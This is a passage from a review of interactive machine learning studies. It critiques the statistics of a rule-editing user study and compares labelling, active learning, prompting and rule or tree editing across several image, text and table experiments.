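Each of the 16 participants did three tasks, so the study had 48 sessions, or about four for each of the 12 combinations of tool and task. Three tools and three sessions per person suggest that each person used each tool once, in which case nobody used two tools on the same images. Comparisons within a task would then be between different people, which loses most of the benefit of a within-subjects design. If the four or so people who used HEPHA on the bird images happened to be quick or careful, that alone could produce a gap between the tools.

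Zhou and colleagues write that HEPHA significantly outperformed ResNet18 in accuracy and time, but they report no statistical test of either measure, whether against ResNet18 or the no-editing version. A rough calculation shows what such tests could have found for accuracy. Suppose that accuracy varies among people using the same tool on the same task with a standard deviation of 10 points, an invented but plausible figure. The 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between two groups of four is then about 17 points either way. The gap of about 40 points to ResNet18 is well outside that margin, even within a single task, but a gap of 9 points is not. Pooling all 16 sessions per tool shrinks the margin to about 7 points, which a 9-point gap would just exceed. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the pooled margin would be about 11 points, and a 9-point gap would fall within it.

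HEPHA beat the no-editing version in all four tasks. If each tool were equally likely to win each task, this would happen one time in 16. The consistency is encouraging, but four wins are too few to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance.

While they worked, participants could see their accuracy on the small holdout set, and all 16 said that seeing the accuracy for each class helped them. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether the accuracies they report come from those same images. If they do, the scores are not independent of the editing, because participants kept the changes that raised them. The share of images each participant had labelled was measured when that participant's accuracy was highest, so the reported accuracies may also be each participant's highest.

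Picking the best of several scores raises the result even when nothing has improved. If five versions of the rules each classify 80 per cent of all images correctly and make their errors independently, the best of the five will score about 88 per cent on average on a holdout set of 30 images. Real versions share many errors, so the effect would usually be smaller. It would still affect HEPHA more than the other tools, because HEPHA users can preview an edit at once and so make more attempts in the same time than users who only label, who have to wait for the next round of learning. The effect could not produce a gap of 40 points, but it could account for part of a gap of nine. Testing on separate images that no participant's tool used for feedback would remove the doubt.

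### Workload and preferences

After each task, participants answered five NASA-TLX items about the tool they had just used. Zhou and colleagues compared the answers with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the difference between each person's two ratings to test whether ratings tended to be higher for one tool. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tools did not really differ.

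| Item | p, HEPHA and no editing | p, HEPHA and ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 0.7248 | 0.1880 |
| Hurry | 0.4697 | 0.7496 |
| Frustration | 0.7559 | 0.2216 |
| Effort | 0.0422 | 0.2078 |
| Own performance | 0.0613 | 0.0009 |

Participants reported feeling that they needed significantly less effort with HEPHA than without editing, and that they performed significantly better with HEPHA than with ResNet18, at the usual threshold of 0.05. But ten independent tests have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 when no real differences exist. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here. Only the difference in perceived performance between HEPHA and ResNet18 remains significant under this correction or Holm's less strict method.

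The surviving result is unsurprising, since participants' classifiers were nearly twice as accurate with HEPHA as with ResNet18. The difference in effort is the only one of the ten that would have favoured editing specifically, but with a p-value of 0.0422 among ten tests, it may well be due to chance. It is too weak to support Zhou and colleagues' interpretation that rule editing is the easier way to improve accuracy.

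They also conclude from the high p-values that rule editing adds no burden, but the test cannot show this. With 16 people, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, so it would often miss a moderate increase in mental demand. To show that two workloads are about equal, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then show that the data exclude a difference that large. This usually takes many more participants.

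The questionnaire's designers also intended people to compare the sources of workload, so that the items could be weighted differently. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, note that researchers often skip this step. In their online survey, the full version slightly raised participants' workload, mainly because the procedure frustrated them rather than because it took longer. Zhou and colleagues analysed each item separately, so missing weights would not affect their p-values. But separate items don't show whether editing is more work overall, since it could plausibly raise mental demand while lowering effort.

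Participants were much clearer about which tool they liked. Fourteen of the 16 found HEPHA the most helpful. Nine of those 14 gave rule editing as a reason, and seven participants praised the recommendations. They also rated individual features on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Answers from 16 participants |
|---|---|
| HEPHA speeds up labelling and saves time | 8 strongly agreed |
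| The no-editing version speeds up labelling and saves time | 4 strongly agreed |
| Seeing the rules is helpful | 11 strongly agreed |
| The generated rules are easy to understand | 12 agreed |
| The blocks make rules easy to edit | 10 strongly agreed |
| Seeing the accuracy of each class helps with refining rules | 16 agreed, 10 of them strongly |
| The suggested objects for predicates are useful | 10 agreed |
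| The suggested images improve the rules | 11 agreed |

Participants' ratings of speed didn't match the measured times. Twice as many people strongly agreed that HEPHA saves time as said so of the version without editing, yet HEPHA took longer on the specialised tasks and about as long on the others. The participants may have been thinking of the time they would need to reach a given accuracy, or time may have seemed to pass more quickly while they edited.

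Several comments concern control. One participant said the interface gave them some control over the model's behaviour and let them use their own knowledge. Another compared editing to building a bot that thinks as they do and labels the remaining images for them. A third noticed that accuracy rose as HEPHA's logic came closer to their own. One would expect this only if the participant's logic was right, since a closer match to a mistaken idea about warblers would have lowered accuracy.

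Some of the participants' enthusiasm for HEPHA may have been politeness. Some participants came from research networks, and all had to say what they thought on recorded video calls. The no-editing version was visibly HEPHA with features removed, so they could easily guess which tool the researchers had built and hoped would do better. Politeness is less of a concern for the accuracy results, though participants may also have tried harder with the tool they thought mattered.

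### What the participants already knew

The experiment provides little evidence about people who cannot program. Four participants had hardly programmed before, and four did not agree that the rules were easy to understand, but Zhou and colleagues do not say whether these were the same people. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and plan to test HEPHA with users who have no background in logic. An experiment on text with 37 non-programmers is more relevant to such users.

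The participants lacked domain knowledge, but a tutorial taught them what to look for. In the eye task, one ratio and one cut-off can be enough for a working rule, so a person who has just learned that a large cup is a warning sign can enter this with a single edit. Without an editor, they can convey it only by labelling eyes one at a time, and will sometimes get them wrong. Editing may therefore help novices especially when somebody can explain the domain to them in a few sentences. Zhou and colleagues call both specialised tasks relatively simple and warn that the findings may not apply to harder ones, such as classifying microscope images of tissue.

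The gap of about nine points could be larger or smaller among the specialists HEPHA is meant for. An ornithologist would make fewer labelling mistakes, which would help the no-editing version most because it receives only labels, but would also write better rules.

Finally, a classifier can score well in these tasks with unreliable rules. One rule that Wang and colleagues print for their occupation task classifies a picture as a chef if it contains a bowl, a cabinet or food. This can work in a collection where all the other pictures show farmers and teachers, but the rule would also classify a picture of an empty kitchen as a chef. A HEPHA user could fix this by requiring the picture to contain a person. However, the accuracy panel would not reveal the problem if the holdout images came from the same collection, because the faulty rule would score well on them too. Zhou and colleagues measured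 how accurate the participants' rules were, but not how many such shortcuts the participants noticed and removed.

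## What labelling more images achieves when real people do it

Labelling demands less of a person than editing rules does. Someone who can tell a kitchen from a bedroom can label photographs of them without knowing how the classifier works or explaining the difference. In the HEPHA experiment, participants who could only label images still reached about 80 per cent accuracy. Active learning is supposed to make each label improve the classifier more.

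### What the usual tests assume

Most tests of active learning replace the person with a program that reveals stored labels, so they leave out human mistakes and fatigue. They also plot accuracy against the number of labels, so a confusing image counts the same as an easy one even if it takes longer to label.

Under these conditions, active learning helps modestly. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) ran such a test 100 times on each of three datasets, which held measurements of breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals rather than images. Each run began with 20 labels and added five at a time up to 120. Averaged over each run, uncertainty sampling beat random selection by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes. The benefit was largest when labels were scarce. On the tumour data, the lead peaked at 2.5 points after 35 labels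 and had shrunk to 0.3 points by 400. The benefit also depended on the measure used. On the telescope data, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points, but when false alarms were capped at 5 per cent, its detection rate for gamma rays was 8.3 points lower than with random selection.

*MedCAL-Bench* (2025) compares methods that use pretrained vision models to choose the first images to label. On three sets of medical images, random choice scored 71.2, 79.5 and 89.0 on average. With CLIP's features, the selection method ProbCover scored lower on all three (70.3, 75.4 and 86.8), and the better methods typically beat random choice by only a point or so. The benchmark leaves out uncertainty sampling because a pretrained model's uncertainty is hard to estimate reliably on a task for which it has no labels yet.

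*Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) tries to improve those estimates. On satellite photographs, its method beat other forms of uncertainty sampling by 3.2 points. On a set of pet photographs, however, CLIP did worse after training on new labels than with no labels, so even correct labels can make a strong model worse.

### Two linguists and a stopwatch

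Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, ran an early experiment with real annotators that did not assume that answers are always right or that every label takes the same effort. They timed two linguists labelling the parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. One had worked on Uspanteko extensively. The other had no experience of it and used a dictionary, but he was a trained field linguist, so he was a non-expert only in that he lacked domain knowledge.

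Both worked under six conditions. The system chose clauses in their original order, at random or by uncertainty, with or without showing the classifier's suggested labels. Baldridge and Palmer then compared the classifiers trained on each set of labels over the first 12,500 seconds of work, about three and a half hours per condition. The table shows how much average error fell relative to the same person working in order without suggestions, followed by the accuracy of that person's labels.

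| Selection | Suggestions shown | Error reduction, expert | Error reduction, novice | Label accuracy, expert | Label accuracy, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | No | – | – | 73% | 75% |
| Random | No | 9% | 13% | 70% | 74% |
| Uncertainty | No | 14% | 19% | 61% | 60% |
| In order | Yes | 6% | 10% | 67% | 73% |
| Random | Yes | 11% | 19% | 68% | 73% |
| Uncertainty | Yes | 15% | 11% | 60% | 60% |

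The clauses the classifier was uncertain about were also hard for both people to label. Without suggestions, label accuracy was 9 points lower on uncertain clauses than on random ones for the expert, and 14 points lower for the novice. Uncertainty sampling still produced better classifiers for both of them than random selection in that comparison.

By Baldridge and Palmer's own measure, the novice did marginally better with uncertainty sampling and no suggestions (19.2 per cent) than with random selection and suggestions (18.6 per cent), although they conclude that the latter worked best for him. Combining uncertainty sampling with suggested labels hurt his results. They plausibly suggest that a person who trusts the classifier will copy its suggestions, which are least reliable on the clauses that uncertainty sampling picks. Suggestions barely helped the expert but did no harm. Because the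 experiment had only one novice and one expert, it cannot separate the effect of expertise from the habits of two individuals.

Baldridge and Palmer also found a problem that cannot arise in a simulation. They measured label accuracy against an older set of annotations, and the expert had changed her mind about parts of the grammar since then. She gave a new label for Spanish loanwords to 8.6 per cent of word parts, compared with 1 per cent for the novice, and every use counted as an error. When the same clause came up twice, the expert's labels matched 88 per cent of the time and the novice's 82 per cent. Some of the expert's "errors" came from consistently applying a new definition.

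### How much wrong labels matter

If people make more mistakes on the cases that active learning selects, the mistakes could in principle cancel its benefit. Uy tested this by adding artificial errors. In one condition every label had the same chance of being wrong. In the other, the chance rose with the difficulty of the example:

q = ρ + γ(d − d̄)

Here ρ is the average error rate, d is the example's difficulty from 0 to 1, estimated by a separate model, d̄ is the average difficulty, and γ sets how steeply the error rate rises with difficulty. For example, if the average error rate is 10 per cent and the average difficulty is 0.3, Uy's formula for γ gives 0.3. The easiest examples then have a 1 per cent chance of a wrong label and the hardest a 31 per cent chance.

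On the tumour data, labelling errors reduced uncertainty sampling's lead over random selection by 0.8 to 1.3 points more when they were concentrated on hard examples than when they were spread evenly. This was true at six of the eight error rates. There was no reliable difference on the other two datasets. Even with 30 per cent of labels wrong, uncertainty sampling's average performance over a run never fell below that of random selection on any dataset. This fits the linguists' results, but every simulated run began with 20 labels that were certain to be correct, which a novice may not be able to supply.

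When the overall share of wrong labels was about the same, Uy also found no evidence that errors near the boundary do more damage than errors elsewhere, and on the telescope data evenly spread errors were sometimes more harmful. The main danger therefore seems to be that uncertainty sampling collects more wrong labels, and getting a second opinion on hard cases should help.

For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), Totakura, Singh and colleagues hired nine or ten online workers for each of three text datasets. On average, the workers labelled 79 per cent of consumer complaints, 74 per cent of news articles and 56 per cent of film plots correctly, and declined to label 3 to 8 per cent of the texts. The researchers used these answers to test eight selection methods. None was consistently best, but methods that had several people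 label the same text tended to beat methods that looked for the single best person to label it.

Asking several people to label the same item helps only when they make different mistakes. All ten workers gave the wrong topic for 89 of the 3,000 news articles, so no vote among them could have recovered the stored answer, though some of those stored answers may be debatable. Accuracy on the news articles also stayed roughly flat as the workers' labels came in, because the classifier had started with 500 correct labels. Totakura and colleagues conclude that a system needs a way to decide when to stop requesting labels.

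### Why clicks, labels and minutes are not interchangeable

A method that needs fewer labels saves work only if each label takes about as long as before. If a random image takes two seconds to label and an uncertain one takes four, a method that reaches the target with 60 uncertain images instead of 100 random ones saves 40 labels but takes the user 240 seconds instead of 200.

Baldridge and Palmer found this effect even in simulations with stored labels, before they involved any people. Uncertainty sampling cut the error on Uspanteko by 7.9 per cent relative to random selection when they counted clauses, but by only 4.6 per cent when they counted word parts, because it tends to pick longer clauses. Counting word parts also hides differences in people's speed. The expert averaged 4.1 seconds per word part and the novice 8.0, so when they worked in order without help, they looked about equally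 efficient by that count but very different when measured by time.

Sporring collects similar cases from segmentation. In one experiment, users spent about four seconds deciding that an outline needed no clicks, which a click count would miss. Rounds with four clicks were faster than rounds with three, and later rounds took longer than early ones, perhaps because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. In a test of Cellpose 2.0, a tool for outlining cells, one annotator had to draw 167 cells by hand instead of 663 when the tool started from a pretrained model and retrained after every image. That count leaves out the time the annotator spent inspecting and correcting the tool's outlines.

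A study can also overstate the time saved if it times only the most favourable part of the work. A physician who outlined 933 hearts with RootPainter3D averaged 122 seconds per heart with assistance on the last ten, compared with 421 seconds by hand. By then the model had learned from more than 900 corrected hearts, so the saving per heart at the end is a poor guide to the saving over the whole project.

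Even when labelling takes the same time, the choice of tool can affect the result. Five annotators outlined cell structures in microscope images with two tools, taking 0.7 seconds per object with each. CellPose gave slightly better outlines for the images they were working on (0.76 against 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the other tool's model did better on new images (0.51 against 0.42). CellPose is therefore the better choice for finishing the current batch, and the other tool for training a classifier to use later.

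### People who want to do more than answer questions

Speed and accuracy also depend on whether people keep paying attention. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which people taught a robot by example. The robot learned faster when it chose the examples itself, but participants found its constant questions annoying and one-sided. Some said they had turned their brain off or lost track of what they were teaching. People in that state can keep labelling but are less likely to notice that something is wrong with the model. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes considering annotators' mood and fatigue when assigning them items to label.

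People also offer feedback beyond labels when they can. In a 2007 study that Amershi and colleagues describe, participants saw paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and could respond however they liked. They gave about 500 pieces of feedback of many kinds, most of which would be lost in an interface that accepts only labels.

A smaller change is to let people choose which examples to label. In earlier experiments, researchers had observed people using ten strategies to pick examples from a scatterplot that placed similar items close together. Some strategies began with dense clusters, some with outliers, and some with places where the classifier's predicted classes overlapped. Bernard, Zeppelzauer and colleagues (2018) turned each strategy into a program in *Towards User-Centered Active Learning Algorithms*. One of them, "equal spread", picks the unlabelled item farthest from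 its nearest labelled neighbour.

The programs were most useful at the start, when a classifier has too few labels for its uncertainty to be a good guide to which images to label. Strategies based on clusters and dense areas did well in this phase, while those based on the boundaries between classes did better later. Some strategies could beat standard active learning. Because these simulations used stored correct labels, they show that people's strategies are sensible, but they don't show that people do better by choosing images themselves than by answering an algorithm's questions. Free choice has one clear advantage for the forest classifier described earlier, because a user who spots a rainforest under the heading "boreal forest" can label it at once, however confident the model is.

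### A classifier in 24 minutes

Most of these studies treat a label as right or wrong by an outside standard. For a category such as "gourmet tuna", the only standard may be the opinion of the person who wants the classifier. *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for such cases, tested with 14 volunteers who did no machine learning work. Each volunteer built a classifier for a different category, such as "pie chart" or "healthy dish".

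The user types a few phrases that describe the category and a few that describe what it is not, such as "canned tuna". CLIP or ALIGN, a similar model, finds matching pictures in a collection of 100 million, and the user marks 100 of them as inside or outside the category. The system trains a small network on the pretrained model's features, then uses uncertainty sampling to select the next 100 images. After five rounds of uncertainty sampling, the user has labelled 600 images.

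The whole process took 24 minutes on average. Labelling a batch of 100 images took 2 minutes and 49 seconds, so labelling took up about 17 of the 24 minutes and computing the rest. Batches of 50 gave better classifiers for the same number of labels, but the user would have had to wait through twice as many rounds of retraining, at one to two minutes each.

Stretcu and colleagues compared users' classifiers with a zero-shot classifier, which uses only the category's name and no labels. Their measure combines precision, the share of images labelled positive that belong to the category, with recall, the share of images in the category that the classifier finds. The users' classifiers were ahead by at least 3 per cent after five minutes and by 16 per cent after 24 minutes, with most of the improvement in the first three rounds. The researchers then repeated the process for 100 ImageNet categories,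 using stored labels instead of users, and again found clear gains over zero-shot classification. Both selection methods they compared were forms of active learning and performed about equally well, so the study shows the gain from 600 labels but not how much of it comes from the way the images were selected. Replacing the pretrained model CLIP with ALIGN also raised the final score from 0.68 to 0.76 for the same number of labels.

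The researchers also had crowd workers label images for the same categories, following instructions that the users had written. Three workers voted on each image. For the seven harder categories, classifiers trained on 600 labels from the user beat those trained on 3,000 crowd labels, which took 9,000 judgements. For some easy categories, such as hair colouring, the classifiers trained on the larger set of crowd labels did better. A user's own labels are therefore most valuable when other people would define the category differently, while a larger set of crowd labels is better when everybody agrees.

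"Hard" concepts were those on which the zero-shot classifier did badly. Some were matters of taste, such as "gourmet tuna" and "healthy dish", but the group also included "astronaut" and "stop sign". Even "stop sign" can mean different things to different people. One volunteer, thinking of self-driving cars, counted only signs in real traffic and rejected posters and drawings. A crowd worker who accepted a poster would have been wrong only by that volunteer's definition.

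The users also labelled the test images. This is the only sensible way to test a classifier for a personal category, but it means that the scores measure agreement with the user, so a classifier trained by someone with a mistaken idea of a healthy dish would score just as well. It also adds checking time that the 24 minutes do not include. The test sets held between 556 and 832 images per category, which take 16 to 23 minutes to label at the users' usual pace, about as long as all the labelling for training.

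### When the definition changes along the way

Agile Modeling works best if users know from the start what they want, but Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agile Deliberation* that users often don't. The researchers studied 20 definitions written by professional content moderators and interviewed five moderators for an hour each. The moderators typically split a category into parts, listed what belonged and what did not, and then looked for borderline images that would expose gaps in the definition. For "beautiful images", one such case was an industrial site that had become a park. The moderators found borderline images slow and frustrating to find. Similarity search returned pictures that resembled each other but weren't borderline, and language models suggested cases without accounting for the cropped, blurred and cluttered images in real collections.

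Agile Deliberation helps users define a concept and classify images by it. For "healthy food", a language model first proposes subcategories such as fresh fruit or fried fast food, with sample images, and the user decides which to include, exclude or ignore. These choices produce a written definition, which also serves as the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that accepts images and text and uses the definition to classify each picture.

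The user then refines the definition in rounds:

1. A language model writes search queries for cases that the definition leaves unclear, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise dressing, and the system retrieves 50 to 100 images for each.
2. The system groups similar images and picks a group, favouring those where earlier answers corrected the classifier or drew detailed comments, with a bonus for groups it has rarely shown.
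3. From that group it displays several images that raise the same question, for example how much creamy sauce is too much.
4. The user labels them and, on disagreeing with the classifier, explains why in a few words.
5. A language model drafts several revised definitions. The system tests each on all the user's labels so far and keeps the best, which the user can edit by hand.

Wang and colleagues chose borderline images by meaning because a model like Gemini may be confident about a picture that people find ambiguous, and unsure about one they find obvious. Uncertainty sampling would then direct the user to the wrong images. But their method draws its queries from the written definition, so it finds gaps in the wording more readily than shortcuts that the model uses but the definition doesn't mention.

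Nine people without professional moderation experience compared Agile Deliberation with a manual method, in which they searched for images and wrote the prompt themselves. Each person had one 90-minute session with each method. They spent about 45 minutes on the definition and then labelled 200 test images. The categories were "healthy food" and "paid to play", meaning clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. The measure was F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

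| Category | Participants' method | F1, zero-shot | F1, definition expanded automatically | F1, participants' definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play | Manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food | Manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Agile Deliberation improved on the zero-shot classifier by 10 to 11 points and on Modeling Collaborator, a system that expands the definition without the user, by 6 to 8. These comparisons are sound because they use test labels from the same people. They show that 45 minutes of a non-expert's attention added information that a language model could not infer.

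The comparison with the manual method is much weaker. Nobody used both methods on the same category, because a participant who had already defined healthy food would have carried that definition into the second session. Each category therefore had two separate groups, of only four or five people each, who understood the category differently. One group agreed with 33 per cent of the zero-shot classifier's "healthy" labels and the other with 73 per cent. The manual group started at 0.82 and had little room to improve, so its slight loss is almost no evidence about the manual method. On "paid to play", where the starting points were closer, Agile Deliberation gained 11 points and the manual method gained 8.

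That three-point advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the "paid to play" definitions to two smaller Qwen models. The manual definitions gained 15 and 12 points over zero-shot classification, while those from Agile Deliberation gained 6 and 10.

The gains in F1 also came with losses in recall. On "paid to play", Agile Deliberation raised precision from 0.35 to 0.57 but lowered recall from 0.80 to 0.63, so the final classifiers missed more than a third of the images their users wanted to catch. Wang and colleagues call the losses in recall minor, but a moderator trying to keep scams off a platform might well prefer higher recall, even with more false alarms.

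Participants did find the work easier with Agile Deliberation than with the manual method. In within-subjects comparisons, they rated effort at 3.1 on average with Agile Deliberation and 4.7 with the manual method, and stress or annoyance at 1.7 and 3.0. Both differences were significant at the 0.05 level. The other four ratings did not differ significantly, and people found it about as easy to write a comprehensive definition either way (4.1 and 4.0). All nine participants preferred Agile Deliberation, though they worked for the organisation that had built it. With the manual method, they tried about seven searches each and often stayed with one kind of ambiguity, such as healthy food served with fried food. One participant said it was hard to think of searches that would contradict a definition without knowing where its borderline lay.

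## The same comparison with text and tables

Experiments on rule editing with text and tables have produced gains, losses and no difference, depending on what people could edit and what the researchers compared it with. With images, HEPHA's editing features added about nine points of accuracy to labelling. Text and tables ought to suit rule editing even better, because words and columns are already readable and people can write rules about them without a vision model that first turns each input into a list of facts. For example, a user can tell a filter to remove comments that contain "idiot", or tell a model to predict a high income for anyone who works more than 50 hours a week.

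### Three ways to build a comment filter

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 university students who could not program to imagine that their YouTube videos about gun control had gone viral. Each student built filters to remove unwanted comments, using three tools in random order for 15 minutes each:

- **Labelling:** the student marked comments "keep" or "remove", and uncertainty sampling chose the next ones.
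- **Rules:** the student listed words and phrases. A rule could require a match from each of several lists and make exceptions for another list, and the filter removed any comment that satisfied at least one rule. This is HEPHA's OR of ANDs, with word lists as predicates.
- **Prompting:** the student described unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if they wished, and the language model GPT-4 decided which comments fitted the description.

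Before building any filters, each student labelled 100 comments as a personal test set, marking 35 for removal on average. The table shows the average differences between the finished filters in percentage points, and an asterisk marks statistically significant ones. Precision falls when a filter removes comments that the student wanted to keep, and recall falls when it misses unwanted ones.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
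|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules minus labels | −0.4 | +9.7* | −2.7 | +3.6 |
| Prompts minus labels | −0.3 | +7.4 | +20.5* | +14.1* |
| Prompts minus rules | +0.1 | −2.3 | +23.2* | +10.5* |

Rules were no more accurate than labels. The standard error of the accuracy difference was 1.9 points, so the results are compatible with rules being anywhere from about four points worse to three points better, but not with an advantage as large as HEPHA's nine points. However, the two experiments did not test quite the same thing, because HEPHA's users could label and edit, while these students had to rely on rules alone.

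Prompts had a much higher F1 than rules but the same accuracy, which is possible because the students wanted to keep most comments. In an invented example, a student wants to remove 35 of 100 comments. A cautious filter removes 16 comments, 8 of them correctly, and a broad filter removes 32, 16 of them correctly. Both make the right decision on 65 comments, as would a filter that removes nothing. But the broad filter has twice the recall, 46 per cent against 23, and an F1 of 0.48 against 0.31. It is better only for somebody who minds seeing an unwanted comment more than losing a harmless one. One student in the study thought a filter that was too narrow was worse than one that was too broad, while another wanted to keep seeing infuriating comments to avoid an echo chamber.

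Prompting was also quick. With prompts, students came within 5 per cent of their best F1 in about five minutes and looked at 53 comments on average, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labels. After that, their prompts improved little, while the rules kept catching more unwanted comments until the end. The gap in F1 between prompts and rules shrank from 15.5 points after five minutes to 10.5 after fifteen, and might have shrunk further in a longer session.

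The tools also used different algorithms. The labels trained a simple statistical classifier on numerical summaries of each comment's meaning, which came from a pretrained language model. The prompts went to a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The rules only matched words, although a language model suggested similar phrases to add. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of writing rules from the effect of using a weaker algorithm to apply them. Prompts would probably do better with today's much stronger language models, but labels might too if they were used to train such a model.

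Students found labelling significantly less demanding and less frustrating than prompts or rules, but when they ranked the three tools for use in real life, no two differed significantly. Labelling suited people with a vague sense of what they disliked, prompts suited clear but general preferences, and rules suited specific topics, such as news of a bombing that had affected the user personally. Labelling could frustrate people who already knew what they wanted, such as one student who wanted to remove calls for violence but could not find any to label.

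### Seeing a fault without being able to fix it

The rule tool highlighted the phrases that had caused each removal, and students understood its mistakes better than those of the other tools. Some mistakes were easy to fix, for example by adding a forgotten spelling. Others came from the limits of word lists. One student wanted to remove personal attacks on organisations, so they made one list of insults and another of organisations. A rule that joins these lists with AND also removes a comment such as "the police did well, you fool", which insults somebody else. The student can see why this happens but can't fix it by changing the words in the lists, because the rule can't express who is insulting whom.

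With prompts, students could describe such relationships but could not control how the model interpreted the description. One student's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and the student could not be sure why. Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, and the filter still let it through. Others could not get the model to separate mild insults from serious ones, or threats from harmless uses of "shoot". Several then made their prompts more like the other two methods by listing the exact words to remove or pasting in examples. The labelling tool gave students even less information about mistakes, since they could not tell which labels had caused them.

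Consistent with these difficulties, precision levelled off or fell after the first few minutes with both rules and prompts. Wang and colleagues observed that students tended to add new categories of unwanted comments instead of narrowing existing ones, and that many found narrowing more mentally demanding. Adding categories raises recall, but the filter still removes the same harmless comments.

### Editing the words that a classifier learns from

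The comment filters kept rules and learning separate. An older approach, explanatory debugging, combines them. The program shows the reasons for each prediction, and the user corrects both the reasons and the predictions. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested this approach in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* with EluciDebug, which sorts messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder.

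EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a method that treats each word in a message as separate evidence. For every word w on its list and every topic c, it estimates how likely the word is in messages on that topic:

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times w occurs in the labelled messages about c, and the sums run over all the words on the list. The starting count p is normally 1, so a word that has not yet occurred does not get a probability of zero. The program multiplies the probabilities of the words in a message, takes into account how many labelled messages each folder holds, and picks the more probable topic. Users can add words to the list, remove them, and drag a bar to change p.

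One edit can have more effect than several labels. Suppose the list has ten words, which together occur 40 times in the labelled messages on each topic. "Stanley", as in ice hockey's Stanley Cup, occurs twice under hockey and never under baseball. Its probability is 3/50 for hockey and 1/50 for baseball, so one mention of "Stanley" triples the odds that a message is about hockey. If the user labels another hockey message in which "Stanley" is the only listed word, that factor rises from 3 to 3.9. If the user instead raises p for hockey from 1 to 7, it rises to 8.0. EluciDebug also rescales the user's setting as more labels come in, so that they do not gradually outweigh it.

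In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. They started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty could edit the words and label messages. The other 37 could only label messages, which they chose themselves.

| Average per person | Labelling and editing | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
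| Words added | 34.5 | – |
| Words removed | 8.2 | – |
| F1 with the short word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With the short word list used during the session, participants who could edit scored eight points higher than those who could only label, a gain close to HEPHA's. However, the list put the labelling-only group at a disadvantage. EluciDebug started with ten words so that users could read and edit them, and the labelling-only version always used the ten that best separated the topics. Kulesza and colleagues later retrained each participant's classifier on all the words in the messages that participant had labelled. F1 for the labelling-only group rose to 0.94, well above the other group's.

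This second analysis used only the labels. The editing group's 47 labels alone gave a score of 0.87, slightly higher than the 0.85 from the same labels combined with about 60 edits to the word list. Much of the benefit of editing therefore seems to have come from compensating for a short word list, which the program needed only so that people could read it.

Editing did have other advantages. When both groups used the short list, each action in the editing group, whether a label or an edit, improved the classifier about twice as much as a label in the other group. That matters to people who will make only a few corrections. The editing group also scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the classifier made its predictions, compared with 10.4 for the other group, and the NASA-TLX showed no sign of extra workload. But the editor may have discouraged people from labelling. Three people in the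 editing group labelled no messages, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56.

### Editing a decision tree to follow a guideline

Rules about a table can mention only its columns, so nobody has to think of the right words. In *Editable XAI* (2026), Chen, Bai and colleagues gave 43 people recruited at a university three prediction tasks, each with four or five columns: whether a person's income is high, whether a house is expensive, and whether a patient has heart disease. They showed the model's reasoning as a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions such as "does this person work more than 36 hours a week?" Fifteen people could only read the tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could edit it with help from CoExplain, a program that suggests improvements.

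To find improvements, CoExplain converts the user's tree into a small neural network that starts with the same logic. Each question becomes a pair of neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no", whose outputs vary smoothly between 0 and 1. If p and q are the outputs for two answers, the network computes "p AND q" as max(0, p + q − 1) and "p OR q" as min(1, p + q). For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give an AND of 0.7. Because the outputs change gradually, ordinary training can find better cut-offs, such as 38 hours instead of 36. The user chooses whether training can change only the cut-offs or the whole structure. CoExplain then turns the network back into a tree.

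Users can also protect parts of the tree. A locked cut-off stays fixed while CoExplain adjusts the others. But when CoExplain reorganises the whole structure, training only penalises changes to a protected rule, so the rule may still change. HEPHA's lock is stronger, because FOIL has to keep a locked clause.

The researchers created a conflict between the users and the model by training the model on one part of each dataset and giving participants a guideline rule that came from the other. They split the income and heart data by gender and the house data by the age of the house. Participants who could edit used the guideline as the starting point for their own trees. The table averages the results over the three tasks.

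| Measure | Read-only | Editing by hand | Editing with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's outputs that people predicted correctly, tree hidden | 63% | 84% | 82% |
| Model's outputs that people predicted correctly, tree visible | 71% | 90% | 91% |
| Model's accuracy on the guideline's data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Model's accuracy on its original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
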